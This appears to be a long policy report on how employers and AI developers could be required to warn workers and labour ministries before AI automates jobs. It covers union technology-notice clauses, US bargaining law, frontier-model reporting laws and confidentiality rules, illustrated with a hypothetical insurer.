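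The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 requires an employer whose staff have chosen a union to bargain in good faith over pay, hours and other working conditions. The employer generally can't change any of these until the two sides reach an agreement or a deadlock. This also works as a disclosure rule, because the employer has to tell the union about a planned change before they can discuss it. The employer may act on other subjects without telling the union, and it is unclear whether a decision to automate is one of those subjects.

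In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a manufacturer should have bargained before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's, because the contractor's employees did the same work under similar conditions. The Court also upheld an order to reinstate the original staff with back pay. Calder would therefore have to bargain before moving unionised claims work to an outside call centre. But Justice Potter Stewart wrote in a separate opinion that the ruling did not require bargaining over investment in labour-saving machinery.

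In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed employers' duty to bargain. A cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed its workers there. The Court ruled that the company did not have to bargain over that decision. When a business decision substantially affects whether jobs continue, the employer has to bargain only if the benefit to labour relations outweighs the burden on the business. In a footnote, the Court left decisions about automation for later cases.

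An AI agent that Calder rents from a software company falls between these situations. The claims go to an outside supplier, as the maintenance work did in 1964, but no other employees do the work, and Calder would call the agent labour-saving machinery. After Fibreboard, many employers had to bargain over contracting out only if the decision depended on labour costs, according to *Subcontracting and the Duty to Bargain*. A union could use Calder's spreadsheet of 500 posts to argue that Calder's decision did, but the Labor Board, which enforces the Act, has since changed its tests. Quackenboss and Meisburg (2020), two lawyers who write for employers, say that unions often have no legal right to bargain over new technology.

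Even when an employer may make a decision without bargaining, it must bargain over the effects on its staff, such as severance pay, transfers and the order of layoffs. The 1981 ruling confirmed this and required the talks to take place early enough to be meaningful. The employer therefore has to tell the union before the layoffs, though possibly long after buying the system. An employer that skips the talks often owes its former staff as little as two weeks' pay.

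Unions can also demand information they need for bargaining or for enforcing a contract. In 1967, the Supreme Court sided with a union that had noticed machinery leaving a factory and asked the company about it. A claims handler is much less likely to notice that the employer has signed a software contract, and a union can't ask about a plan it doesn't know about. A notice clause solves this by requiring the employer to disclose the plan without being asked.

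### Paying for automation around 1960

Early agreements focused on money. In 1959, the meatpacker Armour agreed with two unions to set up a $500,000 fund to retrain and relocate workers who lost their jobs to automation, according to *Time*. Kresge (2020), in *Union Collective Bargaining Agreement Strategies in Response to Technology*, describes an early fund of this type, run by a committee of managers, union representatives and an impartial member. The committee studied the company's modernisation plans, looked for openings elsewhere and paid moving costs.

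Dockworkers in New York won a payment that still exists. They had earned much of their living by loading and unloading loose cargo, and they lost that work to shipping containers that other people packed inland. In November 1960, an arbitration board told employers to pay into a fund for every container that non-union labour loaded or unloaded away from the pier. The rate ranged from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to $1 a ton on ships largely converted for containers. From October 1961, the union could ask for a higher rate if containers were taking away substantially more work, and employers could ask for a lower one if the loss of work had shrunk or never happened.

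The payment depended only on tonnage, so nobody had to prove that a container had put a particular docker out of work. An insurer could similarly pay a fee into a fund for every claim that an AI agent settles without a human handler, which the system would record anyway. At $3 a claim and 150,000 claims a year, the fund would receive $450,000. The fee resembles the tax on automated tasks that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas prefer, except that the money would go to the workers.

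A fixed fee loses value as prices rise. The dockworkers' employers still pay the original $1 a ton, though US consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since 1960. The union made up some of the difference by winning two more royalties of $1 a ton, one in 1971 that now pays for health care and one in 1977 that adds to wages.

### Five agreements compared

Notice has since become the most common right unions obtain over new technology, according to Kresge. The terms vary widely, as the table shows.

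| Agreement | What triggers the duty | Notice | What the employer owes | If jobs go or the employer breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York docks, 1960 | A container that non-union labour packed or unpacked | None | Nothing beyond payment | Up to $1 a ton, paid into a fund |
| Las Vegas hotels, 2023 | AI, robotics or other new technology | Six months | Retraining for workers it affects | Severance pay and continued benefits |
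| Politico, 2024 | New AI tools that materially affect jobs | 60 days | Good-faith bargaining and human oversight | Arbitration |
| East and Gulf Coast ports, 2025 | An intention to use new technology, before any purchase | 120 days of local talks | Staffing levels, expected effects and training | Arbitration, $10,000 a day and a right to stop work |
| New York hotels, 2026 | Any new technology or AI | 120 days | Bargaining before the change | Arbitration |

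The Las Vegas notice period is the longest. If Calder's handlers had the same clause, Calder would have to tell them in September, the month its head of claims first asked for a costed proposal, about an agent due to start in March. Bloomberg Government's *Las Vegas Union Scores AI, Daily Cleaning Wins in Caesars Pact* (2023) reported the terms of the Culinary Union's tentative deal with Caesars Entertainment. Severance pay is $2,000 for each year of service.

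The union also tried to cover systems that do little at first and replace people later. Its secretary-treasurer, Ted Pappageorge, said that if AI has no effect on jobs when it arrives but eliminates some later, "our language kicks in", according to the Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*. This approach suits AI well because a model update can turn an assistant that drafts replies into an agent that settles claims.

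Marriott's 2018 agreements with the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE require 165 days' notice of new technology, but only 30 days' notice before hotels change or expand technology already in use, according to The Meeting Magazines. Under similar terms, an employer whose staff already use an AI assistant could try to describe an AI agent that handles claims as an expansion and give 135 fewer days' notice.

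### How the dockworkers' clause works

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union for dockworkers from Maine to Texas, struck for three days in October 2024. It reached a deal with USMX, the employers' alliance, six days before a second strike was due, after the two sides had settled their dispute over automation, the last contentious issue, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025). The resulting contract, USMX's *Master Contract*, runs until September 30, 2030.

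The employer starts by sending a certified letter to the heads of a joint technology committee and to the local unions. The contract supplies a template for the letter, which has to describe the technology and its effects on safety, productivity, efficiency and capacity. It must also state how many people will work with the technology, what new work it will create for each craft and how each craft's present work will change. The employer promises training and certifies that it hasn't yet bought anything.

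That certification is the most useful part for a drafter, because a purchase leaves an invoice even if the employer denies having a plan. The staffing figure also helps, because it covers posts the employer means to leave empty as well as layoffs. At Calder, an honest letter would have revealed all 500 posts.

The local parties then have 120 days to agree. The employer may demonstrate the technology for about 30 days during the talks, so the union knows about a trial before it starts. If the talks fail, the joint committee has 30 days to settle the remaining issues. Any it doesn't settle must go to arbitration within another 30 days. The arbitrator has 30 days after the hearing to make a binding award.

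If Calder sent such a letter on October 1 and the two sides agreed on nothing, the process would last until about the end of April, plus however long the hearing took, and Calder wanted to start in March. But the clause sets time limits, unlike the German rules on monitoring, so an employer can roughly predict the longest delay. The employer can also skip the process for a minor change that doesn't affect staffing, hours or job functions, if both committee heads agree within 15 days.

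The union can demand an audit of any technology that has been through the process. If the independent auditor finds a breach, the employer pays $10,000 a day into the port's royalty fund. That is $3.65 million a year, roughly the basic pay of 32 experienced dockworkers at $54 an hour, the top basic rate since October 1, 2026. A terminal that saved many more jobs than that might prefer to pay. But if the employer refuses to acknowledge the breach, the union may withhold labour, and a terminal that can't load ships loses money quickly.

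The contract also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, as well as "fully-automated" terminals and container-handling equipment, defining "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". The definition is weak, since one person watching 20 machines is a human interaction. The negotiators were more precise about the cranes that stack containers in the yard, requiring at least one operator per crane while trucks and ships are both being served.

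### What the clauses have achieved

The best-documented result comes from Politico. Its journalists' first contract, ratified in 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain before introducing AI tools that materially affect their jobs, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*. The company introduced two tools without giving notice or bargaining. One published live summaries of political events, including the 2024 Democratic convention, and the other wrote policy reports for subscribers.

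The union filed grievances in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour on November 26, 2025. After months of further talks, Politico agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). The remedy was strong, but it took more than 15 months. The union also had an unusual advantage in enforcing the clause, because the tools' published errors made it easy to show that human oversight was missing. If an accurate system had replaced people, the union could have complained only about the missing notice.

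In Las Vegas, Pappageorge says the union has used its technology protections "multiple times every month" since the 2023 update, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*. This is the union's own count, and it doesn't show how many jobs survived. A 2018 clause already required six months' notice, a say in how employers introduced technology, and benefits for laid-off workers. According to the Culinary Union's *In Las Vegas foodservice workers push back on spread of tech*, MGM began installing drink-mixing machines soon afterwards, and a bartender said in 2023 that they had eliminated many positions.

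No study seems to compare jobs at employers with and without notice clauses. Such a comparison would be hard to do well because unions that win strong clauses are usually strong in other ways. The evidence shows that notice clauses can delay or remove a system when the employer violates them, but they don't stop an employer that complies.

### Robots at Hyundai

Outside the US, the largest recent dispute over automation took place at Hyundai Motor in South Korea. The carmaker plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in its factories. In June 2026, the union was preparing to threaten a strike to win job protections before the robots were deployed, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (2026).

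The union then struck for a combined 60 hours, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) put the lost output at about 55,200 vehicles and the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won, or about $1.7 billion. Hyundai's own estimate was lower, at more than 1 trillion won, according to Lee's *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (2026). The strikes were also about pay, so these losses cannot be attributed to the robot dispute alone.

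On August 25 Hyundai and its union reached a tentative wage deal, subject to a vote by members on August 31. Hyundai said both sides regarded robotics and AI as essential to the company's survival and had agreed to "transparently share information on new projects", according to Prokerala's *Hyundai Motor, labour union tentatively reach wage agreement* (2026). The reported terms set no notice period, don't list what Hyundai must disclose and include no penalty, so the union would have little to enforce if Hyundai told it about a robot line only a week before the line opened.

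### Where bargaining falls short

Most American workers have no union contract that could require notice of new technology. About 6 percent of private-sector employees belonged to a union in 2024. Such clauses are also far from universal in union contracts. *Negotiating Tech* (Kresge, 2025) reviewed more than 500 contracts and drew technology provisions from more than 175 of them, but it doesn't estimate how many workers those provisions cover.

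The best clauses come from industries where a strike does immediate damage and the employer can't move the work. Ships have to dock somewhere on the coast, and a Las Vegas hotel has to serve its guests in Las Vegas. *A letter from HTC President Rich Maroko* (Maroko, 2026) credits the New York hotel union's 2026 contract partly to "the very real threat that we would strike". Calder can move claims to another state, and once the agent handles most of them, a strike by the remaining handlers would matter less. A union in that position has to win its clause before the system works well. According to their parent union, UFCW (2026), food service workers at Iona University in New York State won AI protections in 2026, but only after a dining hall with AI-powered kiosks had opened in August 2025.

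The law requires employers to bargain but not to agree. Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the university rejected a union's proposed AI clause. In the memo, the university claims the right to use AI "in its sole discretion" and offers a committee where the union can raise concerns. Signing a clause like this can leave a union worse off than having no clause, because the employer may argue that the union gave up whatever right to bargain it had.

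Contracts also last a long time. Akerman's *Leisure Law Insider* (2026) reports that New York's hotel union and employers held no full negotiation between 2012 and 2026, so a contract written a decade before ChatGPT still governed the introduction of AI and let hotels bring in new technology unilaterally. The new contract, which runs until June 2034, ends that right, according to the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Enhanced job security*. Its broad trigger, any new technology, should stay relevant longer than a list of products would. The 120-day period may become less suitable if hotels start to change their systems every month, so a drafter could let either side reopen the clause, as the dockworkers' arbitrators did in 1960.

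These clauses usually require notice only to the union. A labour ministry would not receive the dockworkers' letter, even though the letter's staffing figures are better than any in a layoff notice. A law could require employers to send the ministry a copy of any technology notice they already owe a union, at almost no cost to them.

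## Requiring AI developers to report capability gains

An employer can't tell a union about a new system before learning that the system exists, so any earlier warning has to come from the developer. In Calder's case, the developer knew in January what its model could do. Several laws now require AI companies to report on their most capable systems, known as frontier models. But lawmakers wrote these laws to prevent disasters, and the filings contain very little about jobs.

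### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report on each new model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and reporting serious safety incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish the framework and send the risk assessments.

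In the framework, the company has to explain how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from its own internal use of a model. According to DLA Piper (2025), the company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The report on a new model is due by the time the developer makes the model available to others, and it gives the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that puts this information in a model card has complied.

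Normally every quarter, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models. Legislators removed these assessments from the public documents, according to the state Assembly's analysis of the bill.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as a biological weapon attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Lost wages are not property damage, so a developer whose model could replace a million workers could truthfully report no catastrophic risk.

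New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. The amendment defines a large developer by its revenue instead of the computing power it uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference from California's law is how quickly developers must report a serious incident. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists what the report must contain: the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A developer whose model learns to settle car claims would have nothing to report, because the new ability is not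 an incident.

Both laws also use a computing power threshold to decide which models they cover. A developer that finds a more efficient way to train models could build a stronger one below the threshold and would not have to report it.

### The EU and the US federal framework

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to keep technical documentation. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. The documentation covers the tasks the model is meant to perform, and developers must give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Companies that build products on the model also get a version.

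Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10<sup>25</sup> training operations, or of learning that it will. This notification can arrive while the model is still in training, which makes it the earliest report under any of these rules. But officials would learn from it only that a strong model is coming.

The developers must also assess "systemic" risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole. Mass job losses might fit that definition. But the code of practice that many leading developers have signed lists only weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The detailed report is due when the model goes on the market, as Kwon and Casper noted, and the Act largely exempts models that a developer uses only in-house.

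The US federal framework gives officials access to the model itself, which the other rules don't normally do before release. President Trump created it by executive order on June 2, 2026 (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners" (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). If those partners get the model before the public does, the government could see it well over a month before most employers can.

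Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the order's statement that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that a developer that refuses to take part may still face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. It adds that an earlier plan would have given the government 90 days.

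| Rule | What the developer provides | Who receives it | When | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety framework and model reports | The public | Framework reviewed yearly; model report by release | The framework must cover it |
| SB 53 | Incidents and internal-use risks | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; every three months | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The public and a new state office | Incidents within 72 hours | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
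| EU AI Act | Notification, documentation, risk report, incidents | AI Office; some documents to customers | Notification within two weeks; risk report at market launch | Mostly not |
| US framework | Access to the model | National security and other federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Only for a model heading for release |

If all these rules had applied to the model behind Calder's agent, no labour ministry would have received anything. The EU might have received its notification the previous autumn, and California and New York would have received confidential summaries about weapons, hacking and loss of control in April. Federal testers could have had the model in May and would have measured how well it breaks into computer networks. In June, the developer would have published a model card, which might have listed "document processing" among the intended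 uses.

Federal testers could have run a hundred car insurance claims through the model in an afternoon, but they had no instruction to do so. Pillsbury notes that confidentiality and intellectual property protections would cover whatever the developer shared, so the testers might not have been free to pass on the result.

### Models that stay inside the company

The value of an earlier report depends on how long developers keep new models internal before release. The best recent evidence is from Mills, whose sources at Anthropic and OpenAI described internal models far ahead of the public ones. Those sources are anonymous and were worried about safety, so their accounts don't show how much better the internal models are at office work. But some of the results are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for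 more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

The companies have confirmed part of the account. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had pushed back its release schedule. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI did something similar. Postponing training gives everyone, including workers, more time because the capability arrives later, whereas holding back a finished model does not change when the capability arrives and lengthens the period in which only the developer knows about it.

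Some insiders would like companies to keep their best models internal permanently and let outsiders use them only through products for business, science and other fields. Calder could then buy a claims service but never test the model behind it. The developer might argue that it hadn't made the model available to anyone and so owed no report under SB 53. It is unclear whether this argument would succeed, because the law covers making a model available to others for "use", and buying finished claims decisions may not count. The EU exemption for internal models would probably not apply, because it excludes models essential to a service the developer sells.

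OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson's point is a good argument for making developers report capability gains before release, and it applies to jobs as well as safety. A developer can use an unreleased model to do its own customer service or accounts, in which case its staff would be the first to lose work.

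### Proposals to make developers report earlier

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI research done by AI. Amodei took up the idea in a September essay. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that on September 29, six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

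On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five parts:

- A developer would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
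- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with "roughly employee-like access".
- A developer would have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve future ones.
- The law would also moderate the speed at which capabilities advance across the industry.

The first and third parts matter most for disclosure because they would involve someone from outside the company close to the capability date. Evaluators working at the developer in January could have known about the car claims then. But the tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks, so the evaluators would have no reason to ask about car claims.

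The waiting period, which VandeHei and Allen put at 60 to 90 days, would apply only to using a new model for AI research. The developer could still sell the model to insurers on the first day, so the wait would give claims handlers no extra time. Anthropic already waits 14 days before using each new model for such research.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a similar proposal hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and they want developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. They say perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is useful for monitoring. A single general measure like this suits safety rules because a developer can calculate it during training. A labour ministry could do little with it, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in how well they settle claims.

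Stanton reports that Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, plan to make AI legislation a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto it. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

None of these plans would require developers to send a forecast to a labour ministry. Earlier in 2026, Amodei recalled in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had supported both transparency laws and better data on AI's effects on work. Usage data would show only what employers have already begun to do. A duty to forecast would have to be added separately, and Amodei's first principle would be a convenient place for it, since the developer would already be assessing the model before using it internally.

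### A capability notice for labour ministries

The notice would need a trigger that a developer can't avoid by delaying a release. The developer could have to file the notice within 30 days of the model reaching a set score on a standard test of work tasks, or within 30 days of starting to use the model routinely in its own work, whichever came first. A major update would require a new notice.

The table shows what such a notice might have contained in Calder's case. All the figures are invented.

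| Item | The developer's entry in January |
|---|---|
| Task | Settling a routine car claim, from first report to payment |
| Test | 400 invented claims, five attempts at each |
| Reliability | 92 percent of attempts correct; all five correct on 80 percent of the claims |
| Human comparison | 94 percent correct for experienced handlers |
| Serious errors | Paid a claim it should have refused in 1 percent of attempts |
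| Cost | $2 an attempt |
| Expected release | Between May and August, for other companies to build on |
| Not tested | Injury claims, disputed liability, work in insurers' own computer systems |
| Forecast | 60 percent chance that the next model can settle injury claims within a year |

If errors fell at random, a model that got 92 percent of attempts right would get all five attempts right on only 66 percent of claims (0.92<sup>5</sup>). The model actually did so on 80 percent, so its errors are concentrated in the other fifth of claims. An employer that can recognise those claims in advance can send them to handlers and automate the rest, which makes layoffs more likely than one would expect from the average alone.

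The price of an attempt tells a ministry less, because people still have to check the work. Suppose a handler costs $30 a claim, a check costs $4 and the handler redoes every claim that the model gets wrong. If *c* is the price of an attempt, *h* the cost of a check, *H* the cost of a handler doing the whole claim and *p* the share the model gets right, the average cost is

*c* + *h* + (1 − *p*)*H*.

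With these figures it is $8.40, and the cost of handlers' time falls from $30 a claim to $6.40. The model saves money whenever *p* is above (*c* + *h*)/*H*, which here is only 20 percent. But if checking a claim costs $15 because the handler has to read the whole file, the model has to be right about 57 percent of the time to break even, and the cost of handlers' time falls only to $17.40. These calculations assume that checks catch every error.

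The developer knows *c* and can measure *p*. The ministry can estimate *H* from wage data, but only employers that have tried the system know *h*. A notice can therefore show that automation is possible and roughly what it might save. The number of jobs at risk will remain uncertain until the first trials.

### Can developers tell which jobs are affected?

Developers can reasonably object that they sell general tools and can't know what every customer will do with them. If the reporting duty covered only what developers already knew, it would reward those that never tested their models on insurance work.

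The US framework offers a way round this. The NSA decides how to measure hacking ability and sets the threshold itself, without asking developers to guess which hospital or bank a hacker might attack. A labour ministry could similarly maintain a set of work tasks, written with people who do the jobs, and ask developers only to run their models on them. Officials would match the results to occupations and towns. The ministry would have to replace the tasks often and keep them secret, because the results of a model trained on them would be a poor guide to its performance in real work.

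Developers also know more about markets than this objection implies. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic claimed a total addressable market of $30 trillion while preparing to go public. An estimate of that size very probably depends on assumptions about how much paid work AI could do in each industry. A ministry could ask for those assumptions without requiring a new forecast.

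Even an accurate test result can lead to a poor forecast of job losses. The tax advisers in Brüll and colleagues' experiment hardly changed their hiring or firing plans after learning what computers could do. Employers themselves tend to expect more AI layoffs than they make, and a developer knows less about their staffing than they do.

Release dates are uncertain too. Anthropic moved the training of its next model from November to January, so a date it had given a ministry in October would have been wrong within weeks. Developers should have to give a range of dates in the notice and correct it when it changes.

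A ministry should therefore not tell claims handlers that they will lose their jobs because of a notice. It could find out which towns depend on insurance offices, ask insurers about their plans and delay paying for new courses in claims handling. These steps cost little if the forecast is wrong. At Calder, officials would have had 17 months between the January tests and the first layoffs, compared with 60 days under the federal layoff law.

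### Rivals and share prices

A published notice would help competitors. They would learn when to expect the launch and that the task is possible, which might persuade them to train for it. The price of an attempt could also reveal how efficient the model is. Much of this becomes public on release, so the notice would mainly need to stay confidential in the months before. California and New York already accept confidential summaries about internal use, and a ministry could receive capability notices on the same terms.

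If the ministry kept the reports entirely secret, though, handlers would be no better off unless it acted on them. Officials could publish a quarterly bulletin on the kinds of work that new models can do, without naming companies. This would only partly protect developers, because few companies lead the field and rivals could often guess which one had made the gain.

Investors would also react to public notices. If a notice showed that a model could settle a car claim for $8.40, shares in call centre companies might fall and shares in the developer might rise. A developer that needs investors would then be tempted to exaggerate, as employers sometimes do when they credit AI for layoffs. It would gain less from exaggerating in a confidential notice, which an official could check by rerunning a sample of the tests.

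People could still profit by trading on confidential notices. The US rule against selective disclosure covers what listed companies tell investors and market professionals, so it would probably not stop a company from informing a ministry. The STOCK Act of 2012 bars federal officials from trading on information they learn at work. Even so, a ministry would need to limit the notices to a few readers, and most labour ministries have less experience guarding secrets than the NSA.

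### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan an obvious case of regulatory capture. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes its own rules to suit itself, often by making it harder for new companies to compete. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as saying that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He thinks the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

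His point about fixed costs also applies to a capability notice. If running the tests and writing the notices cost $2 million a year, that would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 10 percent for a start-up earning $20 million. Legislators could exempt developers below the $500 million revenue threshold that California uses. The cost would then be at most 0.4 percent of revenue for any developer that had to report, and large companies would gain no advantage from it.

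But the exemption would leave a gap. A start-up could train a downloadable model on insurance files and sell the system that replaces Calder's handlers. The start-up would know far more about claims work than the original model's developer. Supporters of AI safety rules raise a similar concern that users can customise downloadable models until few safeguards remain.

Drafters could ask small companies for much less information. Companies that sell a product for a particular job already tell customers what it does, how accurate it is and how many staff hours it saves. Sending the ministry a copy of that sales material at launch would cost them almost nothing. The material would be biased in the product's favour, but the ministry would learn which jobs the sellers were targeting.

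Other critics want regulation but don't trust AI companies to help write it. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) argues that Trump is wrong to reject rules and that the solution shouldn't be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei partly agrees, writing that self-regulation by large technology companies shouldn't be treated as "a complete solution", since one company that didn't comply could put the public at risk.

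This criticism is a reason not to let developers design a labour notice, since they would prefer tests that make their models look impressive but harmless. The ministry, unions and employers in the affected industries are better placed to choose the tasks. For example, a claims handler would know to include a windscreen claim that turns out to be fraudulent.

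## Protecting secrets and penalising silence

Firms are more likely to obey a disclosure duty if disclosure does them little harm and they face a heavy penalty for staying silent. The drafter of the duty can reduce the harm by limiting who sees the information, and can also set the penalty.

### What firms want to keep quiet

Calder's spreadsheet would show rivals what the agent costs and when it will start, but the handlers only need to know which jobs will go and when. A law can reduce the risk by requiring staffing figures but not prices or suppliers.

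Employers also worry that investors may react badly to a still-uncertain plan and that staff may leave before the system is ready. No confidentiality rule can solve the staffing problem, because the staff are the people the duty is meant to inform, but the employer can pay them to stay. A bonus of four weeks' pay, given only to those still there on the last day, would cost at most $400,000 for 100 handlers earning $1,000 a week.

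### Ways to limit who knows

The simplest way to protect an employer's secrets is to require the people told first to keep them. Under the EU's Information and Consultation Directive, workers' representatives and their experts may not pass on what an employer has expressly told them in confidence to protect its legitimate interests, even after they leave office. An employer may withhold information entirely if disclosing it would, by objective criteria, seriously harm the business, but the representatives must be able to challenge the refusal in court or before a public authority.

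In Germany, a works council member who reveals a business secret can go to prison for up to a year, or up to two years if they did it for money. This applies only to genuine secrets that the employer has expressly marked as secret. In 2015, a regional labour court in Schleswig-Holstein held that an employer could not simply declare a planned staff cut, or its size, to be a secret. Calder could probably stop its German council from publishing the agent's error rates, but not from telling handlers that 100 jobs were at risk.

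Where secrecy applies, it puts the representatives in a difficult position. A council member may know that a colleague about to take out a mortgage will lose her job in June. A drafter should therefore set an end date for the secrecy, such as the day the talks finish.

Employers can also file confidentially with a ministry, if the law protects the filing. New York's pending reporting bill, as published by the State Senate, has no clause keeping individual reports confidential. A journalist could request Calder's report under the state's freedom of information law, and Calder would have to argue that releasing it would damage its competitive position.

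US law protects answers to official statistical surveys much more strongly. An official who leaks a company's answers to the Bureau of Labor Statistics can face up to five years in prison. But the government can use those answers only for statistics, so it can't fine an employer based on them. A drafter could have employers send forecasts to the statistical agency, where they can be frank, and notices of actual layoffs to the department that enforces the law.

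The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have the statistical agency run a voluntary programme in which AI developers and employers could share anonymised data on AI use at work, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Because participation would be voluntary, firms with something to hide could stay out.

Publishing only totals protects firms when each total covers enough of them. Suppose a town has two insurers and the ministry reports that they plan to cut 340 jobs between them. The one that reported 300 now knows that its rival plans to cut 40. Statistical agencies usually suppress totals based on so few firms, or on a group in which one firm dominates. The ministry could instead publish a combined total for the town and its neighbours, though that would be less useful to the town's job centre.

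The ministry can also delay publication. Calder could file its plan in September, and the ministry could publish it when the agent went live in March. Rivals would gain little by then, because Calder's customers and suppliers would already know about the agent. The handlers need notice before March.

California's SB 53 lets developers black out parts of their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they generally have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. The same rule could apply to employers' notices, so that an inspector could later check whether the removed information was really secret.

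### Telling workers before investors

Calder has no shares to trade, but suppose a listed insurer with annual profits of $400 million planned to cut 500 jobs that each cost $80,000 a year. It would save $40 million a year, a tenth of its profits, and investors would very probably want to know. Companies sometimes say securities law prevents them from telling staff before investors.

In the US, the relevant rule is Regulation FD, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000. If a company gives important unpublished information to brokers, fund managers, investment advisers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, the company must publish the same information, at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate and promptly if it wasn't. SEC staff have said that the rule does not cover confidential communications with a company's own employees, even if they own shares.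 It also excludes anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, so a company can tell union negotiators who sign such an agreement. Employees who trade on the news or pass it to someone who does can be liable for insider trading.

A listed company must also report a restructuring plan within four business days of committing to it, if the costs are large enough to matter to investors. For layoffs, the SEC's staff have allowed companies to wait until they have told the affected employees. US securities law therefore allows workers to hear first, but in practice a letter to 300 people won't stay secret, and companies usually publish an announcement the same day.

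The EU's Market Abuse Regulation is stricter. A listed company must publish price-sensitive information as soon as possible. It may delay publication to protect its legitimate interests if the delay doesn't mislead the public and the information stays confidential. Since June 2026, companies have had to publish only the outcome of a long process, not its intermediate steps. Talks with a works council about possible job cuts would probably count as an intermediate step, so the company can usually finish them before it tells the market.

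The people a company consults have to be careful about what they pass on. In a 2005 case from Denmark, an employee-elected director of a financial company told the head of a finance workers' union about a planned merger. The European Court of Justice ruled that such a disclosure is lawful only if it is closely linked to the person's duties and strictly necessary for them. A council member could probably consult an expert who is bound to secrecy, but emailing price-sensitive figures to every handler would be risky. If a leak produces an accurate enough rumour, the company has to publish the information at once.

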